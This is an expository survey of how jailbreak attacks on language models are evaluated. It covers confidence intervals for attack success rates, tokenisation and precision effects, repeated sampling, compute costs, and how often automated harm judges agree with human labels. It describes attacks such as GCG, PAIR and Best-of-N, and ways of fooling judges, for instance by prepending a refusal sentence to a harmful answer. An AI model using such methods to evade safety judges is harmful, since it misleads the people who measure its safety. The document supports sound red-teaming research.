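A test with 100 prompts gives only a rough estimate of how an attack would do on other prompts of the same kind. If $n_s$ of $n$ attempts succeed, the Clopper–Pearson interval that Beyer and colleagues use for the underlying success rate $p$ is

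$$B\left(\tfrac{\alpha}{2};\,n_s,\,n-n_s+1\right) < p < B\left(1-\tfrac{\alpha}{2};\,n_s+1,\,n-n_s\right)$$

where $B$ is a quantile of the beta distribution and $\alpha$ is 0.05 for a 95% interval. With 75 successes in 150 trials, the interval runs from 41.7% to 58.3%. A paper that reports an ASR of 50% from this many prompts has not shown whether the attack works more or less than half the time.

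The 30-point drop without a system message is too large to attribute to sampling noise. Under a standard test for the difference between two proportions, a gap this large would arise by chance alone about once in 80,000 times. The same test gives p = 0.15 for the change of template and p = 0.33 for the change to 8-bit weights, so neither change clearly had an effect.

The gap between 71% and 85% looks significant on its own (p = 0.02), but it is the largest of the ten pairwise gaps between the five setups with a system message. Testing all five together gives p = 0.16. The experiment therefore provides strong evidence that the system message matters, but only weak evidence about the other settings.

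These tests treat each setup as if it had its own set of prompts, but all six used the same 100, so comparing results prompt by prompt could be more informative. If the default template made the attack succeed on 8 more prompts and fail on none where it had worked before, that would be strong evidence of a real effect (p = 0.008). If the attack instead gained 20 successes and lost 12, the ASR would still rise by 8 points, but the evidence would be weak (p ≈ 0.2). The published rates do not distinguish between these cases. GCG also involves random choices, so repeating one setup with several random seeds would show how much the ASR varies when no setting changes.

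A larger test would also help. If the results were independent, a tester would need about 370 prompts in each setup to have an 80% chance of detecting a true rise from 77% to 85%. Common datasets of harmful requests have only 100 to 500.

Beyer and colleagues found the same problem in a comparison of commercial models. OpenAI had reported that reasoning models such as o1 refuse more harmful requests and fewer harmless ones than earlier models. Using a published chart, Beyer and colleagues estimated that o1 correctly handled 274 of 313 harmful requests in one public dataset and Claude 3.5 Sonnet handled 247, a significant difference (p ≈ 0.004). In another dataset, they estimated that o1 answered 232 of 250 harmless requests and Claude answered 222, a difference that was not significant (p ≈ 0.12). The public data therefore supported only the claim about harmful requests, although OpenAI's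 larger internal tests supported both claims.

No one seems to have published a repetition of the six-setup experiment with more prompts or more models in 2026. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, notes that the best evidence on prompt formatting comes from capability tests, where one model's accuracy varied by up to 76 points between formats. It says researchers still need to test whether formatting has a similar effect on safety tests. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) recommends listing the possible versions of an attack in advance and reporting the ASR of each one, along with the highest ASR, the average and the share of requests on which at least one version succeeds. Testing every version requires more test runs, but it would stop researchers from reporting only the setup that gave the best result.

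### AdversariaLLM: checking and storing the tokens

*AdversariaLLM* (2025) describes a toolbox built to control many of these settings. Tim Beyer is the contact for both this paper and the earlier experiment. The toolbox has four modules that exchange data through fixed interfaces:

- **Datasets** supply harmful requests, as well as harmless ones that a model might wrongly refuse, in a single conversation format.
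- **Models** load the weights with corrected chat templates and make the user choose a numerical precision.
- **Attacks** contain twelve methods, some white-box and some black-box.
- **Evaluation** scores the responses through a companion package of judges, JudgeZoo.

A researcher with a new attack can write one module and keep the other three, which partly addresses the complaint that shared frameworks are too rigid. The toolbox still handles every defence as part of the model, so it does not directly support defences outside the model, such as input filters.

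Several of the corrections concern tokens. Llama 2 starts each response with a token for a blank space, which disappears when the software turns the tokens back into text. Attacks that aim for a particular opening to the response have to account for this token. Beyer and colleagues tested GCG on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and found an attack success rate of 91% when the code accounted for the token and 63% when it did not, a gap well beyond sampling noise. The faulty version would have made Llama 2 look much more robust than it was, and the mistake is hard to spot because the printed responses look normal.

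*AdversariaLLM* also reports a gain of up to 28% from fixing tokenisation. This should not count as a second finding, because it concerns the same attack on the same model, matches the 28-point gap in the earlier paper and comes from some of the same authors. The two papers describe the prompts differently, so the group may have repeated the experiment, but no independent group appears to have done so.

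Other token errors lead a test to count successes that nobody could achieve in practice. GCG searches over token numbers, but the user of a hosted model can send only text, and some token sequences cannot arise from any text. Suppose a tokeniser has tokens for "foot", "ball" and "football" and always uses the longest one that fits. An attack might place the token "ball" directly after a request that ends in the token "foot". If someone types the same text, the tokeniser produces "football", so the model receives a different input from the one tested.

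Older tools look for this problem by turning the added tokens into text, tokenising that text again and checking that the result is the same. In the example, "ball" passes this check on its own. AdversariaLLM tokenises the whole conversation at once, so it catches tokens that merge where two pieces of text meet.

The researchers compared the two checks on 750,000 candidates from 3,000 GCG runs. The older check rejected 54.7% of candidates and the new one rejected 56.4%. In 94% of runs, the new check caught candidates that the older one missed. Runs averaged 250 candidates, so the difference is about four candidates per run, which is consistent with nearly every run being affected. But an error that affects nearly every run does not necessarily change the result much. In the six-setup experiment, ASR was 78% with the older filter and 77% with the strict one.

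Measuring the altered image exposes a false success against an image classifier. For a language model, researchers can do a similar check by sending the final text through the ordinary chat interface to see whether the attack still works. This check detects impossible token sequences but not the blank-space error, which makes an attack fail when it should have succeeded.

AdversariaLLM also stores every token sequence that the model received at each step, including the system message and the template's tokens. If two laboratories get different results, they can first compare these sequences. If the sequences differ, the likely cause is the template, the date or the tokeniser. If they match, the second laboratory can feed them directly into its own copy of the model, and any remaining difference must come from the weights, the arithmetic, the decoding or the judge.

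### Rounding errors and changed words

Computers round the result of each calculation, so the order of the calculations can change the final result. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which rounds back to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and adding that to 1,000 gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. Language models compute sums with thousands of terms, and the order of addition can depend on the processor, the software and the number of requests in the batch.

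A tiny difference can change which token the model chooses next when two candidates have almost equal scores. The model then continues from different text, so the rest of the response can change too. In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) compared the 16-bit formats BF16 and FP16 using the same models, prompts and hardware. Between 49% and 100% of responses differed, depending on the model and the benchmark. In one test with a small model, 59 of 100 responses differed, and in 30 of those the two leading tokens were exactly tied in BF16 at the point of measurement.

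Outputs with different wording often receive the same score. On a programming benchmark, Qwen2.5-3B produced identical text in the two formats for only 26.2% of the problems, but its programs had the same pass-or-fail result for 97.6%. Results changed more often on a mathematics benchmark, where the change of format affected whether the same model's final answer was correct for 19% of the problems.

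In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran the Llama model from the six-setup experiment with greedy decoding on two types of graphics processor, using two or four processors and three batch sizes. Across the twelve combinations, its accuracy on three benchmarks had a standard deviation of 0.9 to 1.9 points in BF16 and at most 0.25 points in 32-bit precision. The BF16 variation is smaller than the sampling error of about 4 points in a test with 150 prompts. For a reasoning model, which writes much longer answers, the standard deviation reached 9 points on one short mathematics exam.

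Users of hosted models also cannot control the batch size, which can change the output. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains that the same calculation usually gives identical results on the same processor if the batch size stays the same. On a busy server, the batch size depends on how many requests other people are sending. The laboratory asked a large Qwen model the same question 1,000 times with greedy decoding and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 gave Richard Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

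The laboratory then rewrote the low-level routines so that the order of the sums no longer depended on batch size, and all 1,000 answers were identical. A test workload took 42 seconds with the improved version of these routines, compared with 26 seconds normally. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) later reported an average slowdown of about 34% in another serving system. Slowdowns of this size are probably acceptable for a safety test that needs an exact rerun.

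Some batching differences are too large to be rounding errors. When prompts have different lengths, the software pads the shorter ones, and mistakes in this step can change the input. *AdversariaLLM* replaced Hugging Face's standard batching code with its own. For Llama 3.1 8B, the new code reproduced the response from an unbatched run 71% of the time, compared with 19% for the standard code.

The paper's appendix reports more mixed results for the number of tokens that match before the batched and unbatched responses diverge. The new code did better for five of six models and worse for Phi-3-mini, where the average fell from 54.5 tokens to 45.6. For Llama 3.1 8B, the average rose from 7.5 to 52.9, but it would have been at least 182 if 71% of responses had matched for all 256 tokens. Either many responses were much shorter than 256 tokens or the two measurements used different prompts.

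Requiring outputs to match exactly is also much stricter than requiring the same refusal decision. Kadadekar (2026), in *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, measured how often batching changes whether a model refuses. In the first study, with three small models, automatic scoring found changed labels in 0.51% of the safety tests. Kadadekar reviewed 63 candidate changes by hand and judged 17 to be real changes in behaviour, which implies a rate of about 0.16%. Across 15 models, the automatically scored rate ranged from 0% to 2.39%.

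Kadadekar also reran 55 of the suspicious cases. Labels changed in 22 of them with the standard routines and in none with routines that do not depend on batch size. Batching can therefore change refusals, but these rates are too low to explain a gap of several points between two laboratories. The models were small and the prompts came from fixed datasets. The experiments did not test attacks that search for text that only just works, which might leave a model closer to the point where rounding can change the result.

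Serving software can affect scores more than rounding does. Masoudian, Elchafei and colleagues (2026), in *What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect*, ran three small models in five inference frameworks on tests of factual knowledge and social bias. With greedy decoding, a Llama model's scores moved by an average of 4.9 points when the researchers added LangChain, a layer that handles prompts. The weights and underlying engine stayed the same, so the researchers attribute the change to prompt handling. A Gemma model's scores moved by only 0.2 points. These were not attack experiments, but a tester who names only the model would leave out a setting that matters for some models.

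### One response or a hundred

Greedy decoding makes a test easier to repeat, but most people use chat models with sampling. A model that refuses in its most likely response may still comply in some of the others. If each response has a probability $p$ of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful response in $k$ independent attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

If an attack has a $p = 1\%$ chance of succeeding on each response, its chance of succeeding at least once is 1% with one response and 63% with 100 independent responses. Beyer and colleagues therefore want papers to distinguish between attacks that get one attempt and attacks that get many. More attempts also give the judge more chances to mistake a harmless response for a harmful one.

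Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tested eight attacks on three open-weight models. Changing the number and arrangement of attempts reversed the ranking of two of the attacks. In another experiment, they sent each harmful request 100 times without changing it. At their software's default temperature, half of the requests got at least one harmful response, according to their stricter judge. A paper that samples 100 responses for its new attack and only one for each older attack could therefore report a large improvement even if the new attack adds nothing.

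*The Instability of Safety* (2025) found that refusal decisions changed between runs more often at higher temperatures, with an average rate of 7.8% at temperature 0 and 19.4% at temperature 1. The rate at temperature 0 is far above Kadadekar's, but the two studies used different models, prompts and ways of counting. The paper estimates that judging each prompt by a single response misclassifies 7.6% of prompts, and it recommends at least three responses per prompt. Three responses give a better idea of a model's usual behaviour, but they would often miss a harmful response that occurs 1% of the time.

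### Counting the cost of an attack

Attacks on language models can change the text almost freely instead of working within a perturbation budget, so a fair comparison has to limit each attack's effort. AdversariaLLM records effort in queries, elapsed time and floating-point operations (FLOPs), the individual calculations the computer performs.

AdversariaLLM defines a "query" as one forward pass through the model, but other papers use the word to mean a complete response. A model needs roughly one forward pass for each token it writes, so a 500-token response could count as one query or 500. Beyer and colleagues calculate that PAIR, an attack that needs only text access, can use up to 60 responses from the target and 60 from a second model that writes the prompts. At 500 tokens each, that comes to 60,000 forward passes.

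Elapsed time depends on the hardware, while FLOPs depend mainly on the model and the length of the text. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, use a standard approximation for one forward pass over a whole text:

$$C_{\text{fwd}} \approx 2NL$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $L$ the number of tokens. A backward pass costs about twice as much. For a model with 8 billion parameters, a 250-token response takes $2 \times 8\times10^{9} \times 250$, or 4 trillion FLOPs. In their version of GCG, the search in each step costs about as much as 131 forward passes over a text of roughly 100 tokens, or 210 trillion FLOPs. One GCG step, including the response, therefore costs more than 50 times as much as one step of an attack that only fills in a ready-made template. A table that compares the two after ten steps each hides this difference.

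The result also depends on whether the judge's compute is included. An 8-billion-parameter judge that reads 2,000 tokens needs 32 trillion FLOPs, eight times as much as generating the response it judges. Including the judge reduces the compute ratio between the two attacks from about 53 to 7. Ehghaghi and colleagues include it in their formulas, which makes sense for estimating the compute an experiment needs. A real attacker might read the response instead of using a judge, so papers should report the judge's share separately.

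AdversariaLLM divides computation differently, into the amount used to find a prompt and the amount used to sample responses to it. GCG uses most of its computation on the search. Best-of-N, which needs only text access, uses very little on each prompt but samples many responses. Limits on the number of messages would therefore hinder an attacker using Best-of-N much more than one who runs GCG on a private copy of the model and then sends a single message. A single total for each attack would not show whether such limits might work against it.

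### Different hardware, later dates and closed models

*AdversariaLLM* warns that results may differ slightly on other hardware even when every setting is recorded. A tester can reduce this variation by using 32-bit precision, fixing the batch size, or running routines whose results do not depend on batch size, but these all take extra time or memory. Identical text on every processor is rarely necessary. If a conclusion depends on differences this small, the test probably has too few prompts.

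Dates are easier to handle with open-weight models because a tester can set the date in the template by hand or feed in the stored tokens. Keeping a copy of the weights and the template also protects against later changes to the files the developer distributes.

Experiments that change one setting are unreliable on closed models, because the company can change the weights, the system message or the filters without telling anyone. The JailbreakBench project published the text of successful attacks so that others could check them. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning (2025)* reports that the success rate of the GCG attacks on GPT models then dropped to about 5%, probably because of safety patches. Someone who reran the attacks later might conclude that the original result was wrong, when in fact the model had changed. By contrast, running open models through a hosted service instead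 of locally changed the attack success rate by at most 1 to 3 percentage points.

The JailbreakBench leaderboard automatically records the date of each evaluation and whether the model ran locally. Other researchers can also rescore a closed model's saved responses with a different judge. But if the company has changed or withdrawn the model, outside researchers cannot repeat the attack on the original version or test whether a different system message would have changed the result.

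## Human checks of the automated judges that score language models

A judge decides the result of every attack test in the previous section. If the judge is wrong, the attack success rate (ASR) is wrong even when the template, the tokens and the decoding method are correct. Several groups have checked judges by having people label the same answers. Agreement between the judges and people has ranged from almost perfect to little better than guessing, and much of that variation seems to come from which answers the researchers chose to label.

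### How a judge produces a success rate

The simplest judges search an answer for stock refusals such as "I cannot help" and count everything else as a success. Most recent tests use a language model instead. It can be a classifier trained for this task or a general chat model with written grading instructions. A typical test works like this:

1. The attack sends its version of a harmful request, and the target model answers.
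2. The software passes the answer to the judge, along with the original request.
3. The judge returns a yes or no, or a score for how harmful the answer is.
4. If the judge returns a score, a threshold (often 0.5) turns it into a success or a failure.
5. The software combines the results for each request before it calculates the ASR. If the attack gets many attempts, one flagged answer is usually enough for the request to count as a success.

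Human labels make it possible to measure the judge's mistakes. Let TP be the number of harmful answers that the judge flags, FP the harmless answers it flags, FN the harmful answers it misses and TN the harmless answers it passes. Then

$$\text{precision}=\frac{TP}{TP+FP},\qquad \text{recall}=\frac{TP}{TP+FN},\qquad \text{false-positive rate}=\frac{FP}{FP+TN}$$

Precision is the share of flagged answers that really are harmful, and recall is the share of harmful answers that the judge flags. Precision depends partly on how common harmful answers are. A judge with 90% recall and a 5% false-positive rate has a precision of about 95% if half of the answers are harmful, but only 15% if one in a hundred is. Precision measured on one attack may therefore be badly wrong for another.

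Suppose an attack gets one answer to each of 100 requests and the judge flags 80 of the answers as harmful, for a reported ASR of 80%. People then read the flagged answers and find that half are harmless. The judge's precision is 50%, so confirmed success is 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. The judge may also have missed harmful answers among the other 20, so the true rate is between 40% and 60%.

The formula for repeated attempts in the previous section also applies to the judge's mistakes. If the false-positive rate is 1% and an attack collects 100 harmless answers to one request, the chance of at least one false success is about 63%, assuming the errors are independent. They probably are not, because answers to the same request tend to resemble each other, so the real figure may be lower. But some attacks use thousands of attempts, and Beyer and colleagues want papers on such attacks to account for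 the judge's false-positive rate when they test whether a result is significant.

### Two judges on 5,269,564 answers

Beyer and colleagues compared two popular judges by running ten attacks on 25 models with 300 requests from HarmBench. The judges were HarmBench's classifier, based on the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, and StrongREJECT's, based on the much smaller Gemma 2B. Both scored all 5,269,564 answers. StrongREJECT gave lower attack success rates, which the researchers expected because it defines success more strictly.

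The gap between the judges varied, reaching 25 points for some attacks and 24 for some models. It differed clearly even among four models derived from the same Mistral 7B model. Because the gap was not constant, the choice of judge could change how two defences rank in a paper.

The judges may disagree on far fewer than 25% of individual answers, because all the attacks got many attempts and small disagreements add up. If one judge flags one extra answer in 1,000, and these extra flags are independent, an attack with 250 answers per request gains a success on about 22% of the requests that would otherwise have failed. Nobody labelled these answers by hand, so the comparison does not show which judge was more accurate.

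Human labels do exist for the comparison of OpenAI's o1 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. According to the automated judge, o1 handled 87.5% of the harmful requests safely and Claude 78.9%, the significant difference described in the previous section. OpenAI's researchers then checked the answers by hand, which raised the figures to 92% and 90%. With 313 requests, a gap of two points could easily be chance (p ≈ 0.38). The judge's scores were too low for both models, by 11.1 points for Claude but only 4.5 for o1.

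Changing the judge can also reverse a ranking. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a paper that scored one attack on two Claude models with two judges. A rule-based judge gave an attack success rate (ASR) of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a ChatGPT judge gave 64% for Haiku and 36% for Sonnet. In another study, a judge that matched refusal phrases gave one attack an ASR of 0 on every model, while a newer judge gave it up to 43%, even on GPT models.

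### Four judges on 596 human-labelled answers

*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) tested HarmBench's classifier and three small chat models against human labels on 596 answers. The answers came from the set that HarmBench's developers used to validate their classifier. Three people had labelled each answer, and Gao took the majority label as correct. Gao's figures imply that about 270 of the answers, or 45%, were harmful. The last column of the table, calculated from that estimate, shows the share of answers each judge flagged.

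| Judge | Precision | Recall | Share flagged as harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 83.5% | 97.4% | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.0% | 64.8% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94.0% | 17.4% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 88.9% | 5.9% | 3% |

The same answers would thus give a success rate anywhere from 3% to 53%, depending on the judge. Precision alone would be a poor guide to choosing a judge, since Qwen2.5-7B has the highest precision but misses more than four-fifths of the harmful answers.

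These results are probably not typical of chat models as judges. All three chat models were small, and Gao did not tune their instructions, so his wording may explain some of the low recall. The classifier also had the advantage of its own developers' validation set. *DoubtProbe* (2026), a paper on a defence, reports a much better result for a larger chat model, GPT-4o, which agreed with the majority of three experts on 98.3% of sampled answers. The researchers had picked GPT-4o because it did best on that sample, so the figure may be slightly too high.

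Gao also tested whether harmless extra text could change a judge's decision, by adding a sentence of refusal to the start of harmful answers that the judge had flagged correctly. This reversed between 39% and 88% of the three chat models' decisions but only 0.4% of the classifier's. A target model that apologises and then complies could therefore look much safer than it is. Two people labelled 80 altered answers that had fooled a judge. They disagreed on five, in two cases because the refusal sentence had misled one of them, but all 80 turned out to be harmful.

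Someone with access to the classifier's weights could fool it much more easily. Gao used GCG to add a short string of tokens to the answer and reversed 21 of 30 confident and correct decisions.

### A set of answers that one judge had already flagged

The largest human check is in *A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026). The group overlaps with Beyer and colleagues and used the attack code in AdversariaLLM. *A Coin Flip for Safety* concluded that judges score attacks only slightly better on average than a coin flip, but this result depends heavily on how the researchers chose the answers.

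In one study, researchers used 100 requests from HarmBench to run five attacks on four open-weight models with between 1 billion and 32 billion parameters. The attacks were plain requests with repeated sampling, GCG, a version of GCG that uses a judge's feedback, PAIR, and Best-of-N with up to 10,000 attempts per request. StrongREJECT then scored the answers, and people labelled only answers it had flagged as harmful, because labelling the others would have used most of the budget on obvious refusals.

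The researchers labelled 2,370 answers themselves and paid outside workers to label another 4,272, for a total of 6,642. The introduction gives 6,442, apparently a misprint. Answers were scored from 1 for a clear refusal to 5 for full compliance, and scores of 3 or higher counted as harmful. The paid workers first had to pass a ten-question quiz. When the researchers reviewed 90 of the assignments, they agreed with 95% of the harmful-or-harmless decisions.

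People rated 1,437 answers harmful (21.6%) and 5,205 harmless (78.4%). The paper reverses these percentages, giving 78% harmful and 22% harmless. The counts are more likely to be right, because the paper also reports that the lowest ratings were the most common. By the counts, people rated harmless almost four in five of the answers in this sample that StrongREJECT had judged to be successful attacks. The attacks and models contributed different numbers of answers, so this share does not measure StrongREJECT's precision in general.

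A difference in definitions is unlikely to explain so many false successes. On the human scale, even partial compliance and instructions that would not work in practice counted as harmful. A judge with a stricter definition should therefore miss some answers that people call harmful, rather than flag thousands that they call harmless.

Schwinn and colleagues then tested four other judges (Aegis-Guard, HarmBench's classifier, JailJudge and Llama Guard 3) on a subset of 2,746 answers, with equal numbers of harmful and harmless ones for each combination of attack and model. Guessing would be right half the time. The four judges' average accuracy was 57% according to the paper's text and 53% according to a caption.

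This near-chance accuracy applies only to answers that StrongREJECT had already rated harmful. Suppose an attack produces 1,000 answers, of which 900 are plain refusals that every judge gets right, and StrongREJECT rates the other 100 harmful. A judge that gets 55 of those 100 right is close to chance on them, but its accuracy on all 1,000 is 95.5%. Nobody labelled the answers that StrongREJECT rated harmless, so the study cannot measure the judges' overall accuracy or how many harmful answers StrongREJECT missed.

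The weakness on this subset still matters because its answers determine whether an attack counts as successful. A different threshold would not help much. Schwinn and colleagues calculated the probability that a judge scores a random harmful answer higher than a random harmless one, which is 50% for a judge that cannot distinguish them. For JailJudge on Llama-3.1-8B's answers, it ranged from 48% to 64%, depending on the attack.

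Accuracy also varied with the attack, the model and the topic. On answers to plain requests, HarmBench's classifier was right 45% of the time for Llama-3.1-8B and 58% for the 27-billion-parameter Gemma. The researchers picked this pair from many as an example, and the balanced subset averages only 137 answers per combination, so the 13-point gap is only about twice its standard error. Answers from the larger models were slightly easier to judge on average. Accuracy also differed between categories of harm, perhaps because subtle propaganda is harder to recognise than explicit violence.

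*Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026), a paper on how models refuse, used one of the same judges, Llama Guard 3, and found much better agreement. The judge matched two human raters on 94.8% of 97 answers, and all five errors were harmless answers that it had flagged. But for one control group, the judge gave an attack success rate of 32.3%, while the raters found one harmful answer in 17, or 5.9%. A judge can therefore agree well with raters on average and still be far off in one part of an experiment.

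### When two success rates are comparable

Let $\alpha$ be the true success rate for single answers. Chouldechova and colleagues show that the expected ASR is

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{ASR}] = \text{recall}\times\alpha + \text{false-positive rate}\times(1-\alpha)$$

In their example, an attack really succeeds half the time on both system A and system B, and the judge labels 80% of each system's answers correctly. The expected ASR is nevertheless 46% for A and 60% for B, because the judge misses more harmful answers from A and flags more harmless ones from B. The figures imply that its recall is 76% on A and 90% on B, and that its false-positive rate is 16% on A and 30% on B.

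Errors of this kind occur in practice. The developers of one attack noticed that Claude 2.1 gave safe answers in an unusual way and that their judges often marked these answers as harmful. HarmBench's developers found that the attack success rate fell as the target model's answers got longer. Chouldechova and colleagues suspect that the judge caused this drop, because adding text to the end of a harmful answer does not normally make it harmless. HarmBench fixes the answer length for every model, which makes its tests more consistent, but a judge can still make more mistakes on one model than on another.

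Some comparisons would be invalid even with a perfect judge. One study reported an ASR of 89% for an attack called Generation Exploitation and 31% for GCG on the same Llama 2 model, but Generation Exploitation got 392 answers to each request and GCG got one. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 unaltered requests to a smaller Llama 2 model 50 times each at a temperature of 2. They got an ASR of 83%, close to the 88% that another team had reported for the best of 17 attacks, though that team used a different judge. Text sampled at that temperature is often incoherent, so some of the 83% may be false successes.

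The requests themselves may also be unsuitable. Those 160 came from a study that reported an ASR above 80% for "political activities" on two GPT models. Chouldechova and colleagues compared the ten requests in that category with OpenAI's policy at the time. They found that complying would clearly break the policy for one request, while seven were borderline and two were harmless. One of the harmless requests asked whether the model could write policy proposals for a candidate. Even if a judge correctly detected that a model had complied with it, this would not be evidence that the model was unsafe.

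### JudgeZoo and the effect of a common judge

*JudgeZoo*, the companion package to AdversariaLLM, provides a single interface to 13 published judges and can also be used on its own. According to LLM-QC's *JudgeZoo* page, every judge returns a harm score from 0 to 1, along with any ratings or categories specific to that judge. The package uses each judge's original code where possible and warns users when their setup differs from the published one, for example when a judge that originally used GPT-3.5 runs on GPT-4o.

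This solves the problem that "we used a GPT judge" can refer to many different prompts and model versions. It does not make the judges' scores interchangeable. A score of 0.6 from one judge can mean something different from a 0.6 from another, since each judge has its own definition of harm and its own training data. The warnings also cannot restore a hosted model that the company has withdrawn. By default, judges built for a single exchange receive only the first user message and the last answer of a conversation with several turns.

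Suppose every laboratory adopts the same judge, with a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 30% on all models. If an attack really succeeds on 20% of model A's answers and 40% of model B's, the expected scores are

$$0.9\times0.2+0.3\times0.8=42\%\qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.9\times0.4+0.3\times0.6=54\%$$

The ranking is correct, but model A's score is more than twice the true rate, and the measured gap is 12 points instead of 20. As with a shared wrapper script, ten laboratories could repeat the test with JudgeZoo and all get the same wrong score of about 42%. If the error rates also differ between models, all ten could agree on the wrong ranking.

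Attack developers can also optimize against a shared judge. An attack that uses the judge's feedback, or keeps whichever answer the judge scores highest, can raise its attack success rate by finding the judge's mistakes. Schwinn and colleagues found no clear rise in human-rated harm as attacks ran for more steps. They note that this may be partly because they had kept only answers that StrongREJECT flagged, which had already removed most refusals.

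### Several judges, human samples and corrected scores

Beyer and colleagues recommend reporting results from more than one judge. If the judges disagree, readers know that the ASR depends on which judge is used. Agreement is less informative, because judges often make the same mistakes. Schwinn and colleagues found requests on which their four judges agreed almost unanimously and were usually wrong. The judges' average scores did not clearly match the human ratings either.

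They also propose multiplying the ASR by the judge's precision, as in the 80% example. In the case they highlight, Best-of-N had the highest ASR before this correction and the lowest afterwards. This may overcorrect, because precision is measured per answer and the ASR per request. If precision is 22% and a request has five independent flagged answers, the chance that at least one is harmful is $1-0.78^5$, or 71%. Schwinn and colleagues therefore advise testers to collect several flagged answers per request instead of stopping at the first.

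Correcting for precision does not help with a judge that misses most harmful answers. In Gao's data, the correction lowers the HarmBench classifier's figure from 53% to 44%, close to the human figure of 45%. It lowers Qwen2.5-7B's figure from 8.4% to 7.9%, slightly further from the human figure.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a formula from medical testing that corrects both kinds of error:

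$$\hat\alpha=\frac{\mathrm{ASR}-\text{false-positive rate}}{\text{recall}-\text{false-positive rate}}$$

For systems A and B above, it gives (0.46 − 0.16)/0.60 and (0.60 − 0.30)/0.60, which are both 50%. But the tester needs separate error rates for each system. Using A's error rates for both would leave A at 50% and put B at 73%, widening the false gap from 14 points to 23. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a real case in which applying the same correction to two models produced a confident but wrong ranking. The test used biology exam questions, not attacks, but the arithmetic is the same.

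The correction also adds uncertainty, especially with a poor judge. For example, the true rate might be one-third, with 200 human labels split evenly between harmful and harmless answers. For a judge with 90% recall and a 30% false-positive rate, the formula of Lee and colleagues then gives a 95% interval about 21 points wide, even if the judge scores an unlimited number of answers. With 95% recall and a 5% false-positive rate, the interval is about 7 points wide.

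The main objection to human checks is the labor they require. Beyer and colleagues themselves present the opposing view that automated judges, though imperfect, are "the only practical and scalable approach available" and that researchers keep improving them. The point about labor clearly holds for large experiments. At 30 seconds per answer, one person would need more than 20 years of full-time work to label the 5.3 million answers in their comparison.

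There is also evidence that automated judges are improving. *JailMeter*, a newer judging method, counts an attack as successful only if the answer is complete and serves the harmful purpose. *JailMeter* (2026) reports 97.27% accuracy on 330 human-labelled answers. None of these answers was a refusal, so the set, like Schwinn and colleagues', leaves out the easiest cases. However, the method's developers also built the test, and their definition of success is stricter than the one used for the 6,642 labels. Those labels are public, but nobody seems to have published results on them for *JailMeter* or the strongest models of late 2026.

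Neither point is a good reason to skip a small human check. Beyer and colleagues suggest reading about 100 answers for each new attack or defence, which would take less than an hour at the same speed. If 50 of 100 flagged answers are harmful, the 95% interval for precision is roughly 40% to 60%, so a reported ASR of 80% in a single-attempt test becomes a confirmed rate of 32% to 48%. This range is wide, but it excludes 80%. Reading another 100 answers that the judge did not flag would show whether it misses many harmful ones. Doing both checks for every combination of five attacks and four models would mean reading 4,000 answers, which would take about 33 hours.

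## Outside experts re-examine platforms and tested defences

Attacks on image classifiers can be scored without a judge, but a shared platform can still give all its users the same wrong score. The best-documented case is DEEPSEC, which Xiang Ling and colleagues presented at a leading security conference in 2019. They rewrote 16 attacks and 13 defences to fit one interface. Carlini (2019) examined four of the attacks and one of the defences and found at least one significant flaw in each.

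### An attack that succeeded twice as often when rewritten

DEEPSEC's version of FGSM had a success rate of 30.4% on a model that classifies handwritten MNIST digits, with $\varepsilon = 0.3$. Carlini wrote his own version, ran it on the same model and got 66%. The success rate of JSMA, an attack that changes a few pixels at a time, rose from 76% to 95% when he used the CleverHans version. For BIM and PGD, DEEPSEC reported 75.6% and 82.4%, while earlier research had found 100%, but this comparison is weaker because the earlier attacks were on different models.

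Chance does not explain the gap for FGSM. Carlini ran DEEPSEC's version 16 times and got an average of 32.7% with a standard deviation of 6.8 points, so 66% is almost five standard deviations above the average. The variation is still a problem, because DEEPSEC's results had no error bars. If two equally strong attacks both varied this much, single runs of them would differ by ten points or more about 30% of the time. It is also odd that the results varied at all, because textbook FGSM has no random step and produces the same result every time on the same model and images.

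The flawed defence was DEEPSEC's version of the adversarial training method of Mądry and colleagues. DEEPSEC trained partly on unaltered images, although the method uses only adversarial ones. It also used a small model where the method needs a large one, and stopped after 20 passes through the training data instead of 83. DEEPSEC ranked training on FGSM examples above training on PGD examples, which contradicted earlier results. Carlini thinks the differences from the original method may explain the contradiction.

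Correct versions of all this code already existed in CleverHans. Running both versions on one model would have exposed the faulty attacks before publication.

### Replayed images, averages and mismatched samples

DEEPSEC's comparison of defences would have been misleading even with correct attack code. The platform made adversarial images for an undefended model and then tested each defended model on the same images. A defence can pass this test just by changing the model enough that those images no longer cause errors. Carlini compares such a defence to a computer that stores the bytes of each number in an unusual order. Existing malware would fail on it, but the computer would be no more secure.

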